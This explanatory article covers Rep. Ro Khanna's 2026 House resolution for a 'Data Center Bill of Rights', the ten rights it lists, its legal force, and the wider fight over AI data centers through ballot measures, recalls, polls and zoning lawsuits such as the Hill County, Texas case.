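# Ro Khanna's Data Center Bill of Rights

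## What Khanna proposed and what a House resolution can do

The Data Center Bill of Rights is a proposal by US Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, to give people and communities legal means to refuse data centers or set terms for them. A data center is a building or campus of computers that store data and run software, including artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Khanna introduced the proposal in the House of Representatives in August 2026 as House Resolution 1471 (H. Res. 1471), which lists ten rights and says that Congress should enact them. The resolution would not have the force of law even if the House adopted it.

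The dispute behind Khanna's proposal is about who benefits and who is harmed when AI companies build data centers. Supporters point to investment, jobs and tax revenue. Residents and lawmakers of both parties complain of higher electricity bills, heavy water use and noise, as Edwards (2026) reported in *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills*.

### Where the proposal came from

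Khanna has represented Silicon Valley in Congress since 2017, and some of the companies that build the largest data centers are based in his district. He grew up in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, outside Philadelphia, and may run for president in 2028. In the summer of 2026 he toured 15 Pennsylvania counties to hear from people in places that had lost manufacturing jobs. He said afterward in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A new federal 'Data Center Bill of Rights' took lessons from Philly* (2026) that data centers came up more than any other subject. In other states he had met opposition in "local pockets", but not such widespread anger.

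Khanna was already drafting the Data Center Bill of Rights when his tour began, but the tour shaped it. At the first stop, in Philadelphia, he told his audience that the proposal was coming, as Cole reported in *Khanna proposes data center bill*. When someone asked about New York's moratorium, a temporary halt to new data centers, Khanna answered that such halts should be a "state-by-state, community-by-community decision." By the end of the tour, he was calling for a pause in Pennsylvania and had added a minimum distance of 2,500 feet between data centers and homes, a figure he took from local campaigns over gas wells.

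Khanna had used the same format in 2018, when he published ten principles for an "Internet Bill of Rights". He hoped they would inform data privacy laws and wanted the House to pass such legislation by July 2019, according to The Washington Post's *Silicon Valley congressman unveils an Internet Bill of Rights* (2018). The House passed no comprehensive privacy law by that date.

### The ten rights

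The resolution's umbrella phrase is a "right to oppose" data centers, and it assigns that right to every American and community affected by the construction or operation of an AI data center. In plain words, the right to oppose includes the right to:

1. keep data centers out of residential areas and at least 2,500 feet (about 760 meters) away from homes, schools, childcare facilities, hospitals and nursing homes;
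2. turn down any data center that a developer proposes, by way of an open process in which the community takes part;
3. preserve the power of counties and municipalities to ban or regulate data centers, free of preemption, which is the displacement of a lower government's rules by a higher government's law;
4. adopt statewide pauses until the state protects electricity bills and water supplies and gives communities a real say;
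5. demand that electricity rates and fees not rise for households or small businesses;
6. require clean and reliable energy, with strict limits on noise and air pollution;
7. see an independent public report before approval, covering the project's expected effects on electricity, health, pollution, prices, rents and housing, along with its jobs and its economic impact over ten years;
8. require enforceable community benefit agreements, contracts in which a developer promises specific things such as affordable housing, water upgrades or job training;
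9. make operators disclose expected water use to the local water provider, obtain its written finding of compatibility before approval, and report their use twice a year;
10. require owners, operators and developers to pay a fair share of state and local taxes, and attach labor standards, transparency and clawbacks (terms that make a company repay a subsidy if it breaks the conditions) to any tax break.

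This wording follows Khanna's *Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives*, the draft on his website. The draft leaves the resolution's number and committee blank, and its heading places it in the first session of the 119th Congress, although Khanna submitted the resolution during the second. The official entry, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives* (2026), has the same title but includes the number and gives the correct session. Khanna's press release repeats the ten rights in the draft's words.

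Five "whereas" clauses precede the rights and give reasons for the resolution, but they impose no requirements. They cite more than 4,400 registered data centers, with at least one in every state; developers' use of nondisclosure agreements and shell companies to hide ownership and public costs; water use; air pollution and noise; and the small number of lasting jobs, often fewer than 150 even at the largest sites.

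The draft says that AI data centers could use up to 32 billion gallons of water a year by 2028. *Rep. Khanna Introduces Data Center Bill of Rights* (2026), a release from Khanna's office, puts the number at 33 billion and describes it as a Berkeley Lab projection of the water that hyperscale data centers will consume directly. Hyperscale data centers are the very large ones, usually built for the biggest cloud and AI companies. The release's description is more exact because, although AI drives much of these centers' growth, they also run a great deal of other software.

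### Who decides about a data center now

Several governments share the decisions that the ten rights cover. Cities and counties primarily decide whether a data center can be built on a given piece of private land. They divide land into zones and set the uses allowed in each, and a developer whose project does not fit must ask for a change or a special permit. Many local governments wrote these rules before anyone proposed a data center the size of a factory district. Chris Jordan of the National League of Cities said in Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026) that cities have since been updating their zoning ordinances for buildings of this scale, and that some counties have revised their environmental and water codes.

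Local governments get these powers from their states. A state legislature can generally narrow or override a county's decisions, within the limits of the state constitution. The third right addresses this possibility.

A town council can approve or refuse a data center, but it has no say over what the regional utility charges its customers. State utility commissions generally regulate those retail rates, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate electricity markets, as Saxena (2026) explained in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*. The fifth right, on electricity rates, is therefore mostly a demand on state regulators.

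The federal government has no general license for building a data center, but a project may need permits under federal environmental law, which state or local agencies often issue. Gas turbines that power a site need air permits, for example. *Rep. Barragán Wants the EPA to Publish Annual Data* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Representative Nanette Barragán of California, who pointed to an AI data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that ran dozens of turbines for months without air permits.

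Federal land is the large exception to local control, since a county's zoning generally does not bind the federal government on its own property. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 sought to make federal land available for data centers and their power plants, according to FedScoop's *House bill targets rising rural utility costs from AI data centers*. President Trump and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum have promoted the idea partly as a way around state and local opposition, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). A Republican bill of August 2026 would protect state and local authority over data centers, but its title, as given in PolicySoup's *H.R. 10119 (119th)* (2026), covers only "non-Federal land".

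### What adopting the resolution would do

H. Res. 1471 is a sense-of-the-House resolution, a type of simple resolution that states an opinion. Simple resolutions concern only one chamber of Congress. After a member submits the text, the Speaker refers it to one or more committees, which may send it to the floor or take no action. If a majority of the House votes for it, the resolution is adopted without a Senate vote or the president's signature.

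If the House adopted the resolution, it would declare that Congress *should* enact a Data Center Bill of Rights, but it would not create any legal rights. Someone would still have to write the law, and Congress would have to pass it. If a state legislature overruled a county's data center ban before then, the county could not ask a court to enforce the third right, because no statute would contain it.

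Some coverage blurred the difference between a resolution and a bill. TechRadar's *A step too far?* reported that the measure "would prohibit" data centers near homes, while the press release said more carefully that the resolution "calls for prohibiting" them. The Congressional Record (2026), the official account of each day's business, lists both kinds of measure. On the day Khanna submitted his resolution, Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced H.R. 10041, a bill directing the Secretary of Commerce to study data center sites near military bases, airports and rail hubs. Vindman's proposal is far more modest than Khanna's, but if it passed, the Secretary would have a legal duty to act. Khanna's resolution would not create such a duty. Members also use resolutions for commendations, such as the one two entries below H. Res. 1471 that commends the Chicago Cubs baseball team on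 its 150th anniversary.

Unlike a simple resolution, a bill must pass both chambers in identical words, and the president must sign it or let it become law unsigned. If the president vetoes it, two-thirds of those voting in each chamber can override the veto. House rules also require a bill's sponsor to name the constitutional power on which it rests. That rule does not apply to simple resolutions, so Khanna did not have to say what would give Congress the authority to stop a state from overruling its own counties. He also did not have to define an "artificial intelligence data center", choose an agency to enforce the rights, or set a penalty for violating them.

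A resolution can still gather supporters around a set of demands before anyone has agreed on the text of a bill, and a recorded vote would show where each member stands. Khanna submitted H. Res. 1471 with no original cosponsors, but members can add their names later, and he told the Inquirer that he hoped for backing from both parties.

According to the Congressional Record, Khanna submitted the resolution on August 3, 2026, and the House referred it that day to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on the Judiciary. His office's press release, dated August 6, says he introduced it "today", but the formal date of introduction is August 3. August 6 is the day he announced the plan to the public, as Common Dreams' *Khanna Introduces 'Data Center Bill of Rights' For Communities* describes it. No hearing or committee vote had been reported by early December.

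### The next Congress

If the resolution is still pending when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, as all pending measures do. Khanna would then have to reintroduce the text under a new number for the new House to consider it.

That House will be much friendlier to him. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats in the November 3, 2026 midterms, the most they have won in a general election since 1990. NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026) reports that they led the national House vote by 56% to 42%, the widest margin for either party in 50 years. They will also hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

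Data centers were part of the reason. In an NBC exit poll, 76% of voters opposed new data centers in their communities and 56% called the issue a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*. Voters in 40 jurisdictions across ten states also voted on data center restrictions, and preliminary results showed nearly all of the measures passing.

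From January, Democrats will decide which measures reach the House floor, and they could adopt a sense-of-the-House resolution without Republican votes. A statute would also have to pass the Senate, where opponents can block most bills by prolonging debate, known as a filibuster, unless 60 senators vote to end it. The 56 Democrats would therefore need at least four Republican votes, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). Trump could then veto the bill. With every member voting, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them.

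The investment bank ING considered sweeping federal limits on data center construction unlikely while Trump is in office, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. ING cited the administration's view that the United States needs data centers to compete with China, and disagreement over how much authority belongs to the states. It has been easier to agree on the narrower question of who pays for data centers than on who may refuse them. On December 3, 2026, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which he had endorsed. It forbids utilities to shift the added retail cost of serving data centers onto other customers. It also speeds approval of power plants and transmission lines.

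Other Democrats are already writing bills that would do all or part of what Khanna's resolution asks for. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio, who sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, plans a single "mega data center bill" for the new Congress. Saxena reported that it would combine Landsman's existing proposals on electricity costs and secrecy agreements with new ones on water, environmental effects and the return of land after a data center closes. These subjects overlap with several of Khanna's ten rights, but the outline Landsman has described does not include a local power to reject a project or a minimum distance from homes.

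On December 2, 2026, Representative Debbie Dingell of Michigan introduced a separate measure with nearly the same name as Khanna's, the Federal Data Center Bill of Rights Act (H.R. 11175), according to WEMU's *Dingell introduces "Data Center Bill of Rights"* (2026). Unlike Khanna's resolution, it is a bill. It would create an Office of Data Center Responsibility in the Department of Energy and require data centers to obtain a federal permit, which would depend partly on developers covering the costs their projects create. According to Edwards, residents could comment before the office decides, which is well short of a veto. *New Bipartisan Bill Will Empower Communities Facing Data Center Development* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, describes another bill, from November. Both bills will lapse on January 3, along with H. Res. 1471, unless Congress passes them first.

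Khanna himself had not publicly announced a bill to carry out his resolution, or a plan to reintroduce it, by early December 2026.

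## What a right to oppose data centers means

Khanna put his ten rights under the phrase "right to oppose", which could mean three things. It could mean the freedom to march, put up signs and speak against a data center without being punished. It could mean a say in the procedure, so that residents learn about a project in time and officials hear them before deciding. Or it could mean a community's power to stop a developer from building.

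The First Amendment already protects Americans' speech, peaceful assembly and petitions from government punishment. Police can still arrest demonstrators who block a road or trespass on a building site, and a developer can sue a critic for defamation. Khanna proposed no change to these rules, and his text has no clause on assembly, arrests or lawsuits against protesters. TechRadar wrote in a headline that the proposal would "let protests be more effective", but the article describes local vetoes, impact reports and water disclosures, and no new protection for protesters. Giving councils a firmer power to refuse projects might indirectly make protests more effective.

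The resolution's full title refers to a "right to transparency and local autonomy". Transparency corresponds to a say in the procedure, and local autonomy to a power to decide. The impact report and water disclosures are procedural, while the rights to ban, reject and pause data centers without state interference concern the decision itself. The other items, on electricity bills, energy, community benefits and taxes, set terms for projects that go ahead. None of the ten items protects protesters, though Khanna introduced the list with the word "including", so a later bill could add such protections.

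### Sorting the ten rights

The American legal scholar Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld pointed out in 1913 that lawyers use the word "right" for several different legal relations. Four of them help to sort Khanna's list:

- A liberty is the absence of a duty not to do something. You may wave at a passing bus, but the driver does not have to stop.
- A claim is a right that someone else has a duty to satisfy. If you lend a neighbor $50, the neighbor has to repay you.
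- A power is the ability to change people's legal rights and duties. If you sell your bicycle, the buyer becomes its owner.
- An immunity is protection against someone else's power. If your neighbor signs a contract to sell your bicycle without your permission, you still own it.

Someone who protests outside a town hall is using a liberty, and the council may ignore the protest. If the law entitles residents to an impact report, they have a claim, and someone has to produce the report. A council that can refuse a building permit has a power. If the state legislature cannot undo the refusal, the council also has an immunity.

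The table applies these terms to the ten rights. Khanna named almost none of the enforcers, so the last column lists the bodies that would most likely enforce each right.

| Listed right | Main type | Who would hold it | Who would have to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban data centers near homes | Power | Local governments | Zoning officials |
| 2. Reject a proposed data center | Power, with a claim to an open process | The community, through some deciding body | Zoning officials and courts |
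| 3. Ban or regulate without state preemption | Immunity | Counties and municipalities | Courts |
| 4. Adopt statewide pauses | Power | State governments | State permitting agencies |
| 5. No increase in electricity rates | Claim | Households and small businesses | State utility commissions |
| 6. Clean energy, noise and air limits | Duty on data centers | Affected residents, as a claim | Environmental, utility and local officials |
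| 7. Impact report before approval | Claim | Affected residents | The body that approves the project |
| 8. Community benefit agreements | Duty on developers | The community that signs | Courts, as with other contracts |
| 9. Water disclosure and approval | Duty on operators, with a power for the water provider | The water provider and the public | The water provider and the approving body |
| 10. Fair taxes and conditions on subsidies | Duty on owners, operators and developers | State and local governments | Tax and economic development agencies |

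Some of these classifications depend on how Congress would write the law. A right to "ban" data centers near homes is a power that a local government could choose not to use. If Congress set the distance, developers would have a duty to build at least that far from homes, and residents would have the matching claim. A right to "demand" steady electricity rates is only a liberty if taken literally, since any customer can already demand lower bills. It would add something only if a utility or regulator had a duty to keep rate increases off the bill.

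The four items that begin with "require" are duties on the companies that build and run data centers. Residents beside a site cannot inspect its turbines or audit its taxes, so a public agency would have to write the rules, check for violations and impose penalties. Khanna gave a specific job only to the local water provider, which could stop a project by withholding its written finding. A bill would also have to settle whether residents could sue when an agency failed to act.

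### Who would hold the rights

The resolution gives rights to "every American and community" affected by a data center. An individual could hold some of these rights, such as the right to see an impact report, but not the power to reject a data center, because one resident could then overrule everyone else. Khanna wrote that rejection should come through a "transparent community process", but did not say whether the council or the voters would decide.

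That choice matters most in a divided town. *As Westfield data center permit vote looms* (Paleologopoulos, 2026) reports that about a hundred tradesmen rallied for a data center in Westfield, Massachusetts, in September 2026, while about a dozen residents came to oppose it. Turnout at a rally doesn't show what most of the town wants, and some of the tradesmen may have lived elsewhere.

In March 2026, the city council of Independence, Missouri, approved more than $6 billion in tax breaks for a data center. Opponents tried to force a public vote, but the city refused and a county judge upheld its decision, according to KBIA's *After these Independence councilmembers supported an AI data center, voters ousted them* (2026). Khanna's second right would have changed nothing in Independence if a council vote after public meetings is a sufficient "community process", but it would have given residents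 a chance to stop the project if the process requires a referendum.

A county and a township may also disagree about a data center. Khanna's third right would protect "counties and municipalities" from the state, but it contains no rule for disputes between them. It also may not cover every township. Pennsylvania law treats townships as municipalities, while Ohio's constitution uses "municipal corporations" for cities and villages. If the second right let each affected community reject a data center, either government could block it. If only the government with zoning authority could reject it, state law would determine which government that was.

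A neighboring town that hears the noise is also "impacted", so the resolution appears to include it. Several towns could easily share a claim to an impact report or to noise limits, but a shared power to reject would be much harder to manage. A data center can affect electricity bills throughout a utility's territory, so if every affected town had a veto, the developer might need the consent of dozens of them. A workable bill would have to limit the veto to the host community or define how large an effect a neighbor must suffer to get one.

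A town that wants a data center could simply choose not to use its power to reject one. Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of roughly 800 people, made a similar choice in November 2026 when they rejected, by about three to one, a measure to slow industrial developments, as Thornton and Ford reported in *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres*. The mayor defended the data center as a source of tax revenue. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the measure, complained that construction had begun less than a month after residents found out about the project. An earlier impact report could therefore have mattered even in a town willing to host the data center.

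Khanna's list protects Harwood's choice less than it would protect a refusal. The third right covers local authority "to prohibit or regulate" data centers but does not mention allowing them. A state could not overrule a town's ban, but under the fourth right the state could adopt a pause that blocked a data center the town wanted. A fixed federal minimum distance from homes could also block it.

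### Projects stopped or delayed

Opponents have already stopped some projects without the resolution. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* estimated that at least $156 billion of projects were blocked or delayed in 2025 amid local opposition, moratoriums and lawsuits. The research company 10a Labs funds Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centers, according to Exponent (2025). The figure covers 48 projects, of which developers or officials canceled 31 and delayed 17, according to Industrial Info's *Data center opposition growing across states* (2026). It adds up publicly disclosed project values, so it measures planned investment rather than money lost. Elsewhere, the same Data Center Watch summary gave the total as $152 billion.

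The summary does not explain the method, but Data Center Watch's earlier report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* (2025), does. For that report, researchers searched local news, government filings, petitions and official statements in 28 states. They counted a project as "blocked" if local authorities denied a permit or the developer withdrew in response to opposition, and as "delayed" if it had fallen behind its original schedule but the developer was still seeking approval.

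A developer whose project is counted as "blocked" may still build elsewhere, as one entry in that earlier report shows. Tract withdrew a $14 billion project in Arizona in May 2024 after residents pressed officials not to rezone the land. In August, Tract announced a similar project nearby, with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treated the two as separate projects, so the withdrawn one still made up most of the $18 billion the report listed as blocked.

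Data Center Watch also warned against attributing every delay to opposition. Projects can also fall behind because of power supply, regulation, incentives or market conditions. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* left out this caution when it reported that local opposition "blocked or delayed" the $156 billion. To estimate how much of that total was blocked or delayed because of opposition, researchers would have to compare these projects with similar ones that met little resistance.

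The pace rose in 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 blocked or delayed projects, worth about $130 billion, from January through March. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* estimated that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totaling 2.3 gigawatts of power capacity. The two figures measure different things, because a developer can withdraw before a council adopts any ban, and a town can ban data centers when nobody has proposed one. The Tom's Hardware article gave no source for its estimate, and it wrongly said that voters in Piqua, Ohio, had recalled officials for supporting data center bans, when those officials had supported a data center.

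Opponents can also shrink a project without stopping it. Commissioners in Box Elder County, Utah, unanimously advanced a 40,000-acre data center campus in the spring of 2026 despite local protests. The investor Kevin O'Leary later agreed to roughly halve it and return excess water to the Great Salt Lake, according to NewsGhana's *Seven In Ten Americans Now Oppose Nearby Data Centers*. Residents had help from the president of the state senate, who had asked for a 75% cut.

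### The November 2026 ballot measures

The most careful count confirms news reports that data centers lost 40 of 41 local votes on November 3, 2026. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reported that officials had counted the votes on all 41 measures, and that voters favored new limits or requirements in every case except Harwood. The measures were in ten states: California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota, Ohio and Wisconsin. Ohio had 21 of them, according to UA.News' *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes*, which relayed a CNBC report based partly on a count by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections.

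Other trackers included slightly different sets of measures. Thornton and Ford reported that one of them, Redbud Consulting, found at least 45. These differences do not affect the overall result.

The measures against data centers varied widely. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counted at least six specific bans, despite its headline. Many others limited only facilities above a certain size, typically 25 megawatts of electricity demand, or imposed pauses as short as 180 days. Some required voter approval for major projects. A Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

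A new limit may also come too late to stop a project that already has approvals, because state law often protects them. National Law Review added that limits on new construction could make existing data centers more valuable, because their owners would face less competition and could charge higher rents.

More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so many of the votes took place where opponents were already organized enough to gather signatures. The results show that opposition wins in such places, but not how a randomly chosen town would vote. It is also too early to know how many data centers the new rules will stop.

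### Recall campaigns

Some opponents have tried to remove the officials who approved data centers. Ballotpedia (2026) identified 33 recall efforts related to data centers in the first half of 2026, out of 205 in total. A recall effort usually begins with a petition, and many never reach a vote. In San Angelo, Texas, the city clerk found one petition insufficient (San Angelo LIVE!, *Anti-Data Center Group Fails to Recall Councilman Joe Self*, 2026). In Festus, Missouri, organizers gathered enough signatures to recall the mayor and three council members, but the council refused to hold the vote because the petitions did not allege unlawful conduct.

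In Piqua, more than 70% of voters voted to recall three city commissioners in November, according to unofficial results in WVXU's *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (2026). Voters also approved a ban on data centers, with 67% in favor. Voters in nearby Urbana passed a ban and recalled their mayor, although the city council had already paused the project there for 12 months, according to K99.1 FM's *ELECTION 2026* (2026).

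A recall does not cancel an official's earlier decisions. In Independence, 68% of voters in one district removed Councilman John Perkins in September, but construction of the data center was already underway, according to KCUR's *Independence's AI data center decision cost another council member his seat* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported turnout of 11.5% in *Almost 70% of voters in Missouri city vote to recall council member*. An early enough recall can still stop a project. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials in June 2023, and the new board canceled a $100 million data center the next month, according to Data Center Watch.

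Independence also offers unusually good evidence that a data center changed an election. Bridget McCandless beat Kevin King by more than 17 percentage points in the February 2026 mayoral primary. In March, McCandless voted for the data center's tax breaks, and in April King won the general election by more than 20 points. The timing strongly suggests that the vote hurt McCandless. But King, who had signed the petition for a public vote and promised more openness, also came to support the data center. Many residents may have objected to how the council made its decision as much as to the project itself.

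### What the polls asked

Most national polls in 2026 found that a majority of Americans would oppose a data center near them. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reported 71% opposition in March, compared with 53% opposition to a nuclear power plant. The poll asked about "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence" (Jones, 2026). Half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, while two-thirds of supporters cited economic benefits, especially jobs. One exception was a Politico/Public First poll about data centers within 3 miles of home, which found that 53% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters were opposed but only 33% of Trump's, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*.

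Other pollsters worded the question differently or offered different answers. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reported 61% opposition in the summer, up from 49% in its previous survey, which ended in March. It also let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed local data centers, and 25% did in the summer. The New York Times and Siena University asked about construction "in the U.S.", not in the respondent's own area, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). The table also includes a Heatmap Pro poll from TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) and a November poll from Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*.

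| Poll | Dates in 2026 | People asked | Subject of the question | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | Adults | An AI data center in your area | 71% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | Adult citizens | New data centers in your area | 61% |
| Heatmap Pro | Mid-August | Registered voters | A data center near your community | 75% |
| New York Times/Siena | Early September | Likely voters | AI data centers in the U.S. | 61% |
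| Quinnipiac | September | Voters | An AI data center in your community | 72% |
| Rasmussen Reports | November 15–17 | Likely voters | A proposed data center in your community | 57% |

Surveys repeated by the same pollster show opposition rising. Annenberg found an increase of 12 percentage points over about four months, and Rasmussen found one of 5 points between its June and November surveys. The gap in the table between Gallup's 71% and Rasmussen's 57% does not show a fall in opposition, because the two pollsters used different questions and samples. Annenberg's respondents did not become more pessimistic about AI in general as their opposition rose, so a broader turn against AI probably does not explain the increase. The surveys cannot show whether protests, news coverage or higher electricity bills changed people's minds.

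Opposition also depends on the terms of a project. In June, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 57% of likely voters would keep out a data center that came with no AI-specific rules, compared with 38% when the question included safety rules (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, 2026). The New York Times/Siena poll likewise found more support for limits on data centers (56%) than for a total ban on new construction (38%).

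Opposing a local data center is also different from wanting Congress to act. In June, Rasmussen asked voters whether Congress should regulate data center construction nationally or leave the issue to state and local governments (Rasmussen Reports, *Questions*, 2026). Most did not want Congress involved (Rasmussen Reports, *Data Centers*). Respondents could not choose Khanna's combination of the two, a federal law that would protect local decisions.

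## A local government's power to reject a data center

Khanna's second right, stated in a single line, is to "reject any proposed data center through a transparent community process". Cities and counties can already refuse some data centers, depending on what their zoning code allows on the site and how much authority their state has given them.

### How a refusal works now

If the zoning code lists data centers as a permitted use on a site, the developer can build once the plans meet the code's general standards, such as height limits. Under this "by-right" approval, staff check the plans, and the council may never vote. An old code that doesn't mention data centers may still allow them under a broader category such as light industry. By-right approval is common and keeps local governments from attaching conditions, according to AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions*, a guide for opponents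 of data centers.

Other codes allow data centers in a zone only with a special-use permit, also called a conditional-use permit. The developer applies, officials announce a public hearing, and a board or council then approves the project, with or without conditions, or refuses it. The Sangamon County board in Illinois voted 17 to 10 in April 2026 to grant such a permit for a data center on about 280 acres of farmland. Neighbors can appeal too, and some sued in July. A judge dismissed their case on November 6 after finding that the county had followed an open process, as WLDS's *Sangamon County data center lawsuit dismissed* reported.

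If the code does not allow data centers on the site at all, the developer needs a rezoning, which means the council or county board must change the law for that land. Commissioners in Montour County, Pennsylvania, refused a rezoning request from Talen Energy and Amazon in February 2026, according to the newsletter Development Docket (2026).

Local officials have much more freedom to refuse a rezoning than a permit. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), a lawyers' survey of the arguments open to developers, says a board deciding on a permit acts somewhat like a court because it applies existing standards to one applicant. If the developer appeals, a judge checks whether substantial evidence in the record supports the decision. A council that changes its zoning code is legislating, and judges usually defer to it unless the change is irrational or unconstitutional, or the council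 failed to follow state procedure.

A local council can usually refuse to rezone land for a data center just because residents don't want it. A board deciding on a permit needs more specific evidence, such as a sound study showing that the cooling fans would exceed the code's noise limit at the nearest house. A few states, including Oregon and Florida, review the rezoning of a single site more like a permit, so a council there needs evidence too.

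A town that wants to be able to reject a data center therefore has to change its zoning code before a developer applies. The AI Now Institute recommends listing data centers as a separate use and requiring a special-use permit for every one. Chandler, Arizona, requires explicit approval before a data center can operate. Atlanta will not reconsider a rejected application for 24 months, which stops a developer from wearing down opponents with repeated applications.

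### The legal grounds for overturning a refusal or ban

Courts have decided few cases about data center bans, so developers and local governments rely on older cases about quarries, landfills and housing. Developers can challenge a refusal or a ban on several grounds.

Developers can argue that the local government acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. In June 2026 a developer sued Eagan, Minnesota, over a moratorium on large electrical connections, arguing that only the state utility commission could regulate electricity demand. Some states have also passed laws that limit local power over data centers, according to The Regulatory Review. Local governments usually can't regulate federal land either. San Diego's council passed an emergency ban in November 2026, but it does not cover the downtown Navy land where a developer was considering a 400-megawatt data center, according to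 KPBS's *Congress could give San Diego more say over proposed data center* (2026).

A total ban may also be illegal because it excludes a lawful use of land. States differ on whether each municipality must make room for every lawful use, so Legal 500 is too sweeping when it describes permanent bans as almost certain to fail for this reason.

In Pennsylvania, however, the warning is sound. The state's supreme court struck down a township's ban on quarries in 1967, holding that a total ban needs a stronger justification than a rule that confines a business to certain areas. In 1970 it ruled against Nether Providence, a township whose zoning code did not provide for apartment buildings. A landowner who wins such a case can often build on the disputed site, so a township that bans data centers may end up with less control than one that sets aside an industrial zone for them. Neighboring municipalities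 can reduce this risk by planning together, because a court will then consider whether the whole planning area has room for data centers.

Pennsylvania municipalities also have little power to adopt a moratorium. In 2001 the state's supreme court held that planning law did not let them suspend development while they rewrote their rules. A municipality can instead declare its own zoning code defective, which gives it 180 days to correct the code.

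An otherwise lawful refusal can fail because the council gave too little notice, met without a quorum or broke the state's open meetings law. In many states, a council also cannot suspend an ordinance by resolution, which is a less formal act. Legal 500 adds that a moratorium is more likely to survive if it lasts no more than about 12 months and the council uses the time to write new rules.

A town's definition of a data center can also cause problems. The AI Now Institute advises making it as broad as possible so that developers cannot find loopholes. But Legal 500 warns that a town risks a lawsuit if its definition is broad enough to cover a small server room in a local business. Groton, Connecticut, avoided this problem by banning only data centers larger than 12,500 square feet.

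Developers can also claim unequal treatment. A cryptocurrency mining company sued Hawkins County, Tennessee, over a data center ban on this ground and on due process grounds, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. The county answered that data centers use up natural resources and create pollution and noise. The unequal treatment claim is usually weak because courts generally accept any rational reason for treating one type of business differently from another.

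The most expensive claim against a local government is that it has taken private property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. A regulation can be a taking even if the owner keeps the land. One that permanently leaves the owner with no economically viable use of the land is automatically a taking. Otherwise, courts apply the *Penn Central* test, named after a 1978 Supreme Court case, and weigh the owner's financial loss, the owner's expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action.

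A developer who cannot build a data center can often still farm the land or sell it for another use, so it is hard to prove that the restriction is automatically a taking. A short moratorium is even harder to challenge this way, because the Supreme Court held in 2002 that moratoriums totaling 32 months around Lake Tahoe were not automatically a taking.

A developer's case becomes stronger as the project advances. At some point the developer acquires a vested right, after which rule changes cannot stop the project. Some states require a permit and substantial construction before the right vests, while in Texas the first permit application generally fixes the rules that apply. The vesting date matters a great deal for data centers because developers spend heavily on land, engineering and utility agreements before they start to build.

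### Hill County, Texas

Hill County lies between Waco and the Dallas–Fort Worth area. In early May 2026 its commissioners voted 3 to 2 for a one-year moratorium on new data centers in unincorporated areas, meaning land outside any city. It was apparently the first such moratorium in a Texas county, according to *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit* (Goldenstein, 2026). Residents had complained about water use and electricity demand, and some said data centers already operating in the county had caused problems. FOX 4's *Texas county lifts data center moratorium amid pressure from developer lawsuit* reported that the county attorney, David Holmes, questioned at the meeting whether the moratorium was legal.

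A developer called RCM Hill filed a federal lawsuit on May 27. It had spent more than 16 months and, by its own account, millions of dollars on plans for a 1,235-megawatt data center on 800 acres of unincorporated land. It sued the county and the three officials who had voted for the moratorium, and estimated its possible damages at more than $100 million, according to KXXV's *$100M lawsuit filed against Hill County officials over data center moratorium*. In *RCM Hill LLC v. Hill County*, the company made four main claims:

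- **No authority.** Texas counties have only the powers that the state constitution or a statute gives them, and none of those powers covers a moratorium on development.
- **Taking.** The moratorium made RCM Hill's rights to buy the land worthless, so the county owed it compensation.
- **Due process.** The county had interfered with the company's property arbitrarily and without a fair procedure.
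- **Texas constitution.** The county had impaired existing contracts and applied a new rule retroactively, in addition to violating the state's own guarantees on property and fair treatment.

The claim that the county lacked authority was the strongest. Texas gives most counties no general power to zone, and if the county had no power to adopt a moratorium, its reasons would not have mattered. The taking claim was more doubtful, because the land would still have been there when the one-year pause ended.

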